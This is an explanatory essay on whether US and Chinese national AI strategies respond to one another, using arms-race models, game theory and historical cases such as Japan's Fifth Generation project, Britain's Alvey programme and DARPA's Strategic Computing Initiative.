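# How rival powers' AI strategies and rhetoric respond to one another

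## What counts as one country's AI strategy answering another's?

A national AI strategy is a document that sets out a government's aims for artificial intelligence and the measures it will take to reach them. Governments write these documents mainly for their own ministries and companies, but rivals read them too once they are published. On 23 July 2025, the United States released the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China released its own plan, published in English by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). China's plan could have been a reply, but Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, wrote in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (2025) that the timing "may be coincidental".

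The question matters because politicians often defend AI spending, lighter regulation or export controls by pointing to what a rival has announced. If strategies do answer one another, a change in one country's strategy should lead to a change in the other's. Otherwise, the rival has little influence on the policies it is used to justify.

### Who writes a strategy

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) reviewed 205 countries. It excluded digital strategies in which AI was only one part and plans for a single industry or sector, but accepted documents with other names, such as "action plan" or "policy framework". By that definition, 95 countries have a strategy, and the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region have regional ones.

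China's July 2025 plan fits the definition badly because it is a proposal to other governments, whereas the American plan is a programme for federal agencies. Mok thought Beijing wrote it for a foreign audience, but he was wrong that it came out only in Chinese. The Foreign Ministry's English text is time-stamped 23:55 on the day of release. The AI+ plan, released a month later, is a closer counterpart to the American plan. It is an "opinion" of the State Council (China's cabinet) on spreading AI through the economy.

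A science ministry or an office close to the head of government usually drafts a country's AI strategy. The issuing bodies in *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) include South Korea's science ministry, Singapore's Smart Nation office and the US National Science and Technology Council. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led work on the 2025 American plan and drew on more than 10,000 public comments. In China, more bodies share the work. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government study, describes two lead ministries: the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates strategy and research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology coordinates the testing and fielding of applications. Matt Sheehan explains in an essay for CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade,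 that academics, companies and think tanks also shape policy before it reaches either ministry.

### How much each kind of document weighs

A State Council document carries great weight in China. The council sent the AI+ plan to every provincial government and ministry as Document No. 11 of 2025, as translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The word "opinions" in the plan's title misleads foreigners. *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, from the trade publication OODA Loop, warns that officials expect compliance. Local officials study the wording for hints of what Beijing will favour, according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*. Ministries then write guidance to carry out the plan. One example, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, opens by stating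 that it aims to implement the AI+ plan. Such guidance is a response to Beijing, even if a reader in Washington takes it as a response to the United States.

An American executive order instructs federal agencies and lasts until a president revokes it. Joe Biden signed one on safe AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An action plan has even less legal force. McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the 2025 plan's goals as nonbinding. But legal force is a poor guide to effect. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations and found a completed administrative output for seven, partial implementation of 54, and work in progress on nine. The remaining 33 could not be checked from the public record.

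Advisory commissions can only make recommendations. Congress created the best-known American one, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. Speeches aren't binding, but drafters draw on them. The White House quoted Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 Paris speech in its plan five months later.

Think-tank and academic papers have no authority, which foreign readers can easily miss. Two of the 40 documents in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official Chinese texts, are scholars' proposals for an AI law. Sheehan notes that analysts abroad now often translate Chinese policy documents within days. That speed helps, but a government that responds to a scholar's draft is responding to something its rival never adopted.

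### Terms for the exchange

A counter-plan is a plan that a government adopts at least partly because a rival announced one. The definition includes "partly" because governments rarely act for a single reason.

In game theory, tit-for-tat is a rule for a repeated two-player game: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move. A player who follows it is never the first to stop cooperating, and cooperates again once the other player does. In ordinary use, the phrase means any exchange of like for like, usually a hostile one. National strategies seldom fit the game-theory sense, because each combines dozens of measures, some friendly and some not, and there is no agreed definition of a round.

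A race frame is language that presents AI development as a contest with a winner and a loser. The White House used a clear race frame in its 2025 plan, writing that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it "just like we won the space race". Talk of competition is milder. In China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 plan), the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). That phrase doesn't imply that any country will finally win. But the State Council also wanted a "first-mover advantage", which comes close to a race frame.

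A Sputnik moment is a rival's achievement that supposedly shocks a country into action, named after the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It differs from "super intelligence" as the US government now uses the phrase. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", so "super intelligence" in later American documents may simply mean AI in general.

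### Four relations between two plans

Suppose Arvonia, an invented country, publishes a plan in March to build ten public computing centres and train 50,000 engineers. In September its rival Belmark publishes a plan for twelve centres and 60,000 engineers, with a line in the preface about other countries moving fast.

Belmark's plan might be a parallel development that would have come out much the same if Arvonia had published nothing. Belmark's companies ran short of the same chips and skills as Arvonia's in the same year, and its science ministry had been drafting the plan since the previous autumn.

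Belmark's policy might be emulation, which means copying a rival's policy because it looks successful. Belmark's officials toured the first Arvonian centre, liked it and went home to build their own, as they might have done after visiting a friendly country.

If Belmark's generals instead concluded that the centres would serve the Arvonian army, and the cabinet decided that Belmark must not fall behind, then the plan is a reaction to a threat.

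A plan is harder to classify when a rival's move is only a pretext for it. Belmark's science minister had asked for the centres in three successive budgets, and the treasury had refused each time. Arvonia's announcement gave her an argument that worked. Belmark's plan still counts as a counter-plan because the money came in response to a rival's move, even though the minister already wanted the centres and nobody in the cabinet was afraid.

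The two texts are identical in all these stories, but the stories would diverge if Arvonia cancelled its centres. A frightened Belmark might scale back, while the science minister would look for another foreign example. Real governments' motives are harder to identify than Belmark's, because real governments tend to contain both worried generals and opportunistic ministers.

### Five tests

Dates can rule out some replies, because a document cannot respond to something its drafters could not have known about, but coming later does not make a document a reply. Completion and release dates both matter. The State Council completed its 2017 plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July, so a foreign announcement in between could have affected the launch but not the text. Published dates can also be inconsistent. ChinaTalk dates the AI+ plan to 28 August 2025, but its own count of 34 days after the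 American plan gives 26 August, the date in the zh-ai-community index. Anticipation is a bigger difficulty, since Trump publicly ordered the American action plan in January 2025, giving Beijing six months to prepare a response before the plan was published.

Explicit mentions of a rival are easy to check. They are good evidence of whom a plan's drafters wanted readers to think about, but weaker evidence of why they wrote the plan. The White House's 2025 plan has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". In 2017 the State Council wrote only of "the world's major developed countries", and the Chinese plan of July 2025 names no rival. Counting names can miss a response, since Chinese drafters may well have the United States in mind without writing it down. It can also exaggerate one, since a minister looking for a pretext has every reason to name the rival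 as often as possible.

Borrowed content is better evidence that one strategy answers another when it is unusual, such as an odd target or a distinctive phrase. General resemblance is weak evidence, because two governments may be responding to the same event. The US and Chinese governments both promoted open-source AI in the summer of 2025, and ChinaTalk links both choices to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose freely downloadable model had startled the industry that January. Neither government needed to copy the other. Looking for borrowed content also misses replies that work by contrast. Mok read China's offer to share technology as a bid to fill a void that Washington had left, and a reply of that kind would borrow nothing.

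Testimony from drafters is the only direct evidence of motive, so it offers the best chance of distinguishing fear from imitation or pretext. But it is scarce and self-serving, and it comes after the event from people who each saw only part of the process. ChinaTalk reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the AI+ plan, said in a September 2025 interview that the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". He seems to mean a domestic concern, though the phrase could also cover falling behind the United States. American drafters are easier to identify and interview. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball as the primary staff drafter of the 2025 plan, whereas the State Council credited no ministry or person for the AI+ plan.

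The last test is whether the plan was coming anyway, which statutes, earlier plans and official calendars can help show. Congress had by law required a document like the White House's National Security Science and Technology Strategy of August 2026, as The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) points out. The strategy's warning about losing the technological advantage to China, described in Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), is therefore not enough to show that it was a reply. China's July 2025 plan builds on an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI. The Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) traces China's 2017 plan to domestic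 economic reform and industrial policy, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds intelligent computing in a Chinese technology plan of 2006.

Evidence of this sort shows that some plan was already coming, but not that the rival had no effect on its budget, tone or release date. In July 2025 Beijing could have altered a few sentences after reading the American plan, but it is hard to believe that officials wrote thirteen points from scratch in three days. A prior commitment may also have been a response to the rival. Congress required the 2026 strategy in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which it passed with China very much in mind.

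### The main documents, 2014 to 2026

The dates of Trump's orders come from the administration's page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Most Chinese dates since 2017 come from the zh-ai-community index, and the Chinese entry for July 2026 comes from China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The dates for Britain, India and Singapore come from *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025).

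| Date | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | China, State Council | Guidelines for the integrated circuit industry |
| November 2014 | US, Department of Defense | Defense Innovation Initiative ("third offset") |
| May 2015 | China, State Council | Made in China 2025 |
| July 2015 | China, State Council | Internet Plus opinions |
| October 2016 | US, National Science and Technology Council | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*; AI research and development plan |
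| December 2016 | US, White House | *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* |
| 20 July 2017 | China, State Council | 2017 plan |
| December 2017 | China, industry ministry | Three-year AI industry action plan |
| April 2018 | Britain | AI Sector Deal |
| June 2018 | India | National Strategy for AI |
| 11 February 2019 | US, Trump | Order on maintaining American leadership in AI |
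| November 2019 | Singapore | National AI Strategy |
| March 2021 | US, National Security Commission on AI | Final report |
| September 2021 | Britain | National AI Strategy |
| October 2022 | US, Commerce Department | Export controls on advanced chips for China |
| October 2023 | China, Xi | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 30 October 2023 | US, Biden | Order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
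| October 2024 | US, Biden | National security memorandum on AI |
| 23 January 2025 | US, Trump | Order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI |
| April 2025 | European Commission | AI Continent Action Plan |
| 23 July 2025 | US, White House | America's AI Action Plan |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 26 August 2025 | China, State Council | AI+ plan |
| 24 November 2025 | US, Trump | Order launching the Genesis Mission for AI in science |
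| 11 December 2025 | US, Trump | Order on a national policy framework for AI |
| March 2026 | US, White House | National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2 June 2026 | US, Trump | Order on advanced AI innovation and security |
| 17 July 2026 | China, planning agency and other departments | Action plan on international AI cooperation |
| 18 August 2026 | US, White House | National Security Science and Technology Strategy |
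| 14 September 2026 | China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| 29 September 2026 | US, Trump | Order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" |
| 16 October 2026 | China | Draft export controls on listed technologies |

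## Why might rival plans feed on each other?

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes only to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a rival's coast and cut the rival off from its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thought the German navy was indeed aimed at Britain, but that the British often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

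The dilemma is worse for a state that thinks being caught unprepared would be disastrous. Jervis cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in that one weapon, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Governments could divide over AI in the same way. A government that sees AI as a useful industry can take its time responding to a rival's plan, but one that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the others has to react early, with little evidence.

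Fear can also narrow the options officials consider. Jervis reprints a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

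An AI plan threatens a rival less directly than a fleet does. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. But it also notes that Europeans turned their early industrial lead into military power and by 1914 occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A government that knows this history may well worry about a rival's civilian plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars mostly reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, though some build the security dilemma into their models of technology races.

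### Threats that provoke, weakness that invites

In a later essay, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasts two accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, each side arms for safety, fails to see how its arming looks to the other, and takes the other's response as proof of hostility. The usual example is 1914. In the deterrence model, war comes when a state lacks the strength or credible threats to dissuade a challenger. The example is British conciliation of Germany in the 1930s.

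Suppose that Arvonia, the invented country from the earlier example, publishes an ambitious AI plan and its rival Belmark answers with a bigger one. Both models can explain Belmark's answer, but they predict different responses from Arvonia. On the spiral model, Arvonia thinks its own plan was harmless, so it sees Belmark's as unprovoked and adds more money. On the deterrence model, Arvonia sees that it cannot get far ahead and eases off, whereas silence from Belmark would have encouraged it to push harder. A counter-plan alone therefore doesn't favor either model, and an observer has to wait to see how the first country responds.

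In Jervis's account, deterrence also requires a state to show that it will do something unwelcome if, and only if, the other side does something prohibited. If Belmark intends to build twelve computing centres whatever Arvonia does, the centres give Arvonia no reason to hold back, except perhaps by making the contest look hopeless. A threat to restrict chip exports unless Arvonia stops a specific activity would fit this account much better.

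Which model applies depends largely on what the rival wants, and that is usually what's in dispute. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that most scholars accept both models as explanations of war, but that there is little guidance in the literature on when each will dominate.

Spirals also differ in their causes. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates tragedies from blunders. In a tragedy, nobody misperceives anything. A state knows that its measures will alarm the other side but sees no other way to be safe. One kind of blunder comes from the false belief that threats make rivals give way. Another comes from misunderstanding a rival's interests, often because a state doesn't realise that it poses a threat. Better information about the rival could prevent either blunder, but it would do little for two governments that already understand each other and are still afraid.

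### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his arms-race model as a pair:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Here x is the first country's level of arms, y is the second's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The number k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms. The number a measures what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that a country's existing arms exert on further increases. The constant g is grievance, a push to arm regardless of what the rival does. In the second country's equation, l, b and h have the same meanings as k, a and g.

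When the model is applied to AI plans, x and y stand for the ambition of each country's plan, measured in a common unit such as yearly spending. Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, so that x equals y. Ambition stops changing when dx/dt is zero, so the first equation becomes 0 = 0.5x − x + 1, which gives x = 2. If neither country reacted to the other, each would settle at 1. Half of each country's ambition is thus a response to the other even though neither has misread anything, which in Van Evera's terms makes that half tragedy.

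If each government instead reads the other's ambition as 1.5 times its true size, the reaction term rises from 0.5x to 0.75x, and the level at which both settle doubles to 4. Each country is at 4 but believes its rival is at 6. If each reads the other's ambition as twice its true size, the reaction term becomes x, which exactly cancels the drag. Only the grievance of 1 remains, so both plans grow by one unit every period and never settle.

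| How each side reads the other's ambition | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 |
| True size | 2 |
| 1.5 times true size | 4 |
| 1.8 times true size | 10 |
| Twice true size | None; both keep rising |

The damage grows much faster than the error, and it also spreads to a country that makes no error. If only the first country misreads its rival, by a factor of 1.5, it settles at 2.8, and the second country, which reads its rival correctly, rises to 2.4 in response.

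These numbers are invented, and Richardson himself said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments in the model never look ahead, bargain or discover that they have misread a rival. They also never run out of money. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter ridiculed a 1958 study for also ignoring budget limits. According to the study, the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might then drive the West to build half a million missiles. Wohlstetter pointed out that these would have cost more than the entire national product.

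It is also hard to tell from data whether the model is right. Richardson saw the rapid growth of military spending in the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for it. Smith objects that a strong arms lobby in each country, or a third country that worried both, could produce the same growth without the two reacting to each other. In AI, a technical breakthrough could be a common cause of this kind. Even for military budgets, which are far easier to measure than ambition, Smith finds limited evidence of a stable relationship of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

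The model is still useful for asking how much of an AI plan's ambition is a reaction to a rival (k) and how much would be there anyway (g).

### Tit-for-tat and the misread move

Unlike the countries in Richardson's model, which react automatically, players in game theory choose what to do. The standard game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so in a single round both defect and end up with 1 instead of 3. Jervis notes that this reasoning no longer holds when the game repeats indefinitely, because a player who defects today can expect to suffer for it later.

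The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous around 1980, when he invited game theorists to enter computer programs in tournaments of the repeated game. Tit-for-tat won twice, although it was among the simplest entries. Two players who follow it start by cooperating and then copy each other, so they each score 3 a round as long as both see correctly what the other has done.

Suppose cooperating means letting advanced chips cross the border and defecting means blocking them. In round 2, a strike at an Arvonian port delays a shipment, and Belmark mistakes the delay for a ban.

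| Round | Arvonia | Belmark | Arvonia's score | Belmark's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates, but Belmark sees a defection | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

From round 3 on, the two countries take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Both are following the rule correctly, and each is responding to a real defection by the other in the round before. A second mistake could make things worse. If Belmark misread Arvonia's cooperation in round 5 as another defection, both would defect from round 6 on and get 1 a round each.

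A more forgiving rule ends the cycle. Suppose each country ignores one defection in three, chosen at random. Sooner or later, the country whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates instead, and both go back to scoring 3 a round, after two retaliations on average. A rival still wouldn't gain by defecting in every round, since it would average about 2.3, less than it would earn by cooperating. But a country can be too forgiving. If it retaliated only after two defections in a row, it would ignore the port strike altogether, but a rival could exploit it by defecting every other round, averaging 4 and leaving it with 1.5. Deterrence theorists worry about this kind of exploitation, while spiral theorists worry about the cycle of retaliation shown in the table.

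National AI strategies fit this game badly, partly because each one mixes friendly and unfriendly measures. They also appear too slowly. China's State Council issued its 2017 plan and its AI+ plan eight years apart, and at that pace there are too few rounds for either side to learn the other's rule. The government that receives an answer may also not be the one that made the first move. Jervis makes the related point that leaders cannot bind their successors to any promise between states.

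The moves are also ambiguous. When Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, he was reversing a domestic opponent's policy, but an official in Beijing could reasonably have read it as a move against China. Each strategy also has many writers, who don't all remember the rival's last move the same way. Governments could still retaliate against each other on a narrower subject, such as export controls, where moves are easier to see and date. By the same logic, they could also answer a friendly step with one of their own.

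### The Cold War dispute over action and reaction

American officials and scholars argued for decades about whether the United States and the Soviet Union had armed in response to each other. Paul Warnke, later President Jimmy Carter's arms control chief, thought they had. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a specialist blog, quotes his warning that buying unnecessary weapons as bargaining chips would bring "only a comparable response from the other side".

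Wohlstetter attacked a central assumption of that view, that American planners always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then armed against the exaggerated version. He collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the Defense Secretary's annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51 cases, and even the top of the range reached the true number in only nine. For intercontinental missiles, the middle forecasts averaged two-thirds of the real figure.

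He also doubted that exaggerating a threat must lead to a build-up. A threat that looks overwhelming can make a response seem pointless, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used that argument against a large missile defence system. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, a bigger perceived threat always produces a bigger response.

Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against the claim of constant exaggeration, at least for the 1960s, but weaker evidence against the claim that rivals react to each other, because a government that underestimates its rival can still react to it, only less than it would if it saw clearly. His better evidence is that American spending on strategic forces fell from its high 1956–61 level while the Soviet missile force grew rapidly. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* quotes his conclusion that there can be no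 race "between parties moving in quite different directions".

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) uses Brown's line to argue that American restraint doesn't bring restraint from others. In Richardson's terms, Brown was saying that the Soviet k was close to zero and the Soviet g was large. The institute, an American think tank, relies heavily on interviews with former officials, several of whom had run the policies in question and were unlikely to blame themselves for an arms race. But it also quotes less partisan work, such as the Pentagon's own history of the competition, completed in 1981, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every sweeping generalisation, including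 action-reaction cycles and fixed Soviet designs.

The institute's strongest example in favor of deterrence is the American deployment of missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20, which was followed by a treaty abolishing both sides' weapons of that class. Jervis gives more weight to changes inside the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms removed the enormous obstacles to arms control that had existed under his predecessors. Both the deployment and the reforms came before the treaty, so the order of events doesn't show which mattered more.

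### Causes at home and copying abroad

The Soviet Union may have built weapons mainly for domestic reasons. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which the National Institute for Public Policy also quotes, found that Soviet defence factories' need for steady production drove the number of weapons. It also found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in quality. AI plans could show a similar split, where a rival's breakthrough might decide which technology a plan favours while ministries and companies at home decide how much money it gets.

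Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, raised a broader objection in the mid-1970s. He argued that weapons come out of bargaining among armed services, laboratories and politicians, so it can be misleading to ask what "the United States" was reacting to. The same objection applies to AI strategies, which also pass through many offices with interests of their own. But these interests don't make the rival irrelevant. Jervis points out that a military-industrial complex makes cooperation harder even for states that are content with the status quo. A lobby that wants money regardless of what the rival does has reason to encourage its government to overestimate the rival's plan.

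Governments may also copy their rivals. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute wrote in 1965 that some new weapons had provoked no reaction from the other superpower, while others had provoked imitation instead of a direct counter. The distinction is useful for understanding AI plans because a government that fears its rival's advantage, unlike an imitator, may build something quite different from what the rival has built in order to blunt that advantage.

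The most useful evidence would come from moments when one side cuts back, as in the story of Arvonia's cancelled centres. Historians can look for them in budgets and drafting records, and researchers can test statistically whether one side's hostile statements tend to follow the other's.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Spiral | Drafters privately call their own plan defensive and the rival's hostile; each answer brings a larger one; restraint by one side calms the other |
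| Deterrence | The rival slows down after a strong answer and speeds up after a weak one |
| Interests at home | Ministries or companies asked for the same measures earlier; the money keeps flowing after the rival cuts back |
| Copying | Drafters studied the foreign policy's results; the plan also borrows from friendly countries; interest fades if the policy fails abroad |
| A shared cause | Countries with no quarrel between them adopt similar plans soon after the same technical breakthrough |

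## Did earlier technology plans provoke counter-plans?

In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than expected, which provides almost the same test as a rival cutting back. In August 1958, after Sputnik, American intelligence analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961 the analysts had satellite photographs and estimated that there were between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the true number was probably four.

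Until 1961, the American missile build-up was a reaction to an overestimate of the Soviet force. After that, officials had to justify it on other grounds. The Kennedy administration did not reduce its plans to match the corrected estimate. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because it expected the Soviet force to grow, as it later did.

President Dwight Eisenhower also responded to Sputnik by creating the Pentagon research agency later called DARPA. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that its first job was partly to restrain the armed services, which were proposing projects as ambitious as an army base on the moon. In 1982 a DARPA official cited a Japanese computer plan in a proposal for more than $600 million.

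### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In Tokyo in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer to observers from Britain and fourteen other countries. MITI called it the fifth generation because engineers counted four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to very dense chips. The new computer was meant to work on many parts of a problem at once, understand speech and reason with stored knowledge. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher 1987), a thesis based on interviews with 61 people, put the planned cost at about £700 million. In January 1984, the Earl of Bessborough gave the House of Lords a lower figure, about $500 million from the Japanese government (Hansard 1984).

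MITI was itself responding to American dominance. It had spent two decades helping Japanese firms compete with IBM, and many people in Japan thought their industry still relied too much on foreign ideas. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, pointed out in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that even the new project built on foreign work. Logic programming came from Marseille and London, and dataflow, a way of organising calculations in parallel, came from MIT.

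Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that the government delegations in Tokyo concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. From the start, then, they had reason both to copy Japan and to fear it.

McCarthy was calmer about the project, and thought Western computer scientists were using it as "an occasion for spurring their colleagues and their governments". When he wrote, the project's institute had about forty engineers, all under 35 and on loan from computer companies for three years, though it was due to grow. On a visit, he had asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and learned that nobody was.

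### How a British budget dispute became a reply to Japan

In Britain, the lobbying started before anyone had been to Tokyo. In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for university research, planned to cut its microelectronics funding by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke, of the electronics company GEC, and David Thomas, of the council's own Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided the best way to fight the cut was to propose a large national programme modelled on ESPRIT, a European scheme then in preparation. Two university researchers had separately been asking for a special programme in AI. MITI's invitation reached London also in September.

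The Tokyo mission gave all of them a better argument. In January 1982 the returning delegates joined research-council officials and committee chairmen for a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford. They proposed spending £250 million over five years, focused solely on AI. Keliher concludes that by then the struggle over research funds had become a British response to Japan.

Leading companies asked for an inquiry, and the government chose John Alvey of British Telecom to chair it. His report of September 1982 raised the cost to £350 million but moved the programme further from Japan's. The sum for AI research fell from £30 million to £26 million, while chips and software engineering gained £65 million between them. The committee also rejected a central laboratory like Japan's. The programme borrowed more of its content from ESPRIT, the European plan, than from Japan's. The executive responsible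 for the chip section adapted the ESPRIT draft, and told Keliher, "We've already bloody well done this in the context of Europe".

Ministers were reluctant to name Japan as the rival. In July 1982 a junior industry minister told the Commons that the term "Fifth Generation" came from Japan, but he justified the inquiry by the technology's importance to British industry (Hansard, 1982). When the government launched the programme on 28 April 1983, its prepared statement referred only to "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). When peers questioned him, Lord Trefgarne named Japan and then said that Britain had to "respond in an appropriate way". Alvey, by contrast, presented his inquiry as a response to the Japanese programme in an article called *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (1983).

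The government agreed to pay about £200 million of the £350 million, but Trefgarne said this would not add to departments' existing allocations over the planning period. At least at first, Japan's plan affected where British research money went more than the total amount.

For Clarke and Thomas, Japan was a pretext, but the delegates seem to have been sincerely worried. Without their trip, the lobbyists would probably have got a smaller programme and less of the minister's time.

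### ESPRIT came first

The dates suggest that ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology, was not a response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Viscount Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived ESPRIT in 1979, and consultants were working on it by late 1980. Keliher therefore calls it "in no way a response" to the Fifth Generation. However, *Project START*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists ESPRIT among the responses to Japan, and Treleaven agrees.

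He is right about the idea but may overstate the effect on the money. Davignon's group of twelve large manufacturers finished the full proposal only in May 1982, seven months after the Tokyo conference, and Bessborough put the cost of the main programme at about $1.3 billion. An alarming plan from Japan probably helped their case. But Davignon was worried about the growing market share of American and Japanese companies, and would have been even without MITI's announcement.

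### What DARPA did with the Japanese plan

The American government's main response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, a DARPA programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted such a programme because he thought that tight budgets in the 1970s had left computer research underfunded, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its plan. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

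Cooper came to believe that the Fifth Generation was no major threat. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted computers that could translate languages, and that they had chosen the wrong technical path. But the project gave him what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting new money.

Kahn's drafts support the same conclusion. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason, calling AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983, under pressure from Cooper to show clear military uses, he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival but kept the technical core of chips, computer design and AI. The final plan of October 1983 had "New-Generation Computing Technology" in its title, an echo of the Japanese name. It seems unlikely that either country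 was Kahn's real reason for the programme, since it changed so little when he switched rivals.

Congress took Japan more seriously, much as it later did with China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI, and Feigenbaum gave the same warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista told him to spend substantially more.

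Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought it was far behind, but Cooper still used fear of Japan to argue for the programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he claimed to have made the trip specifically to gather material for the case. Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

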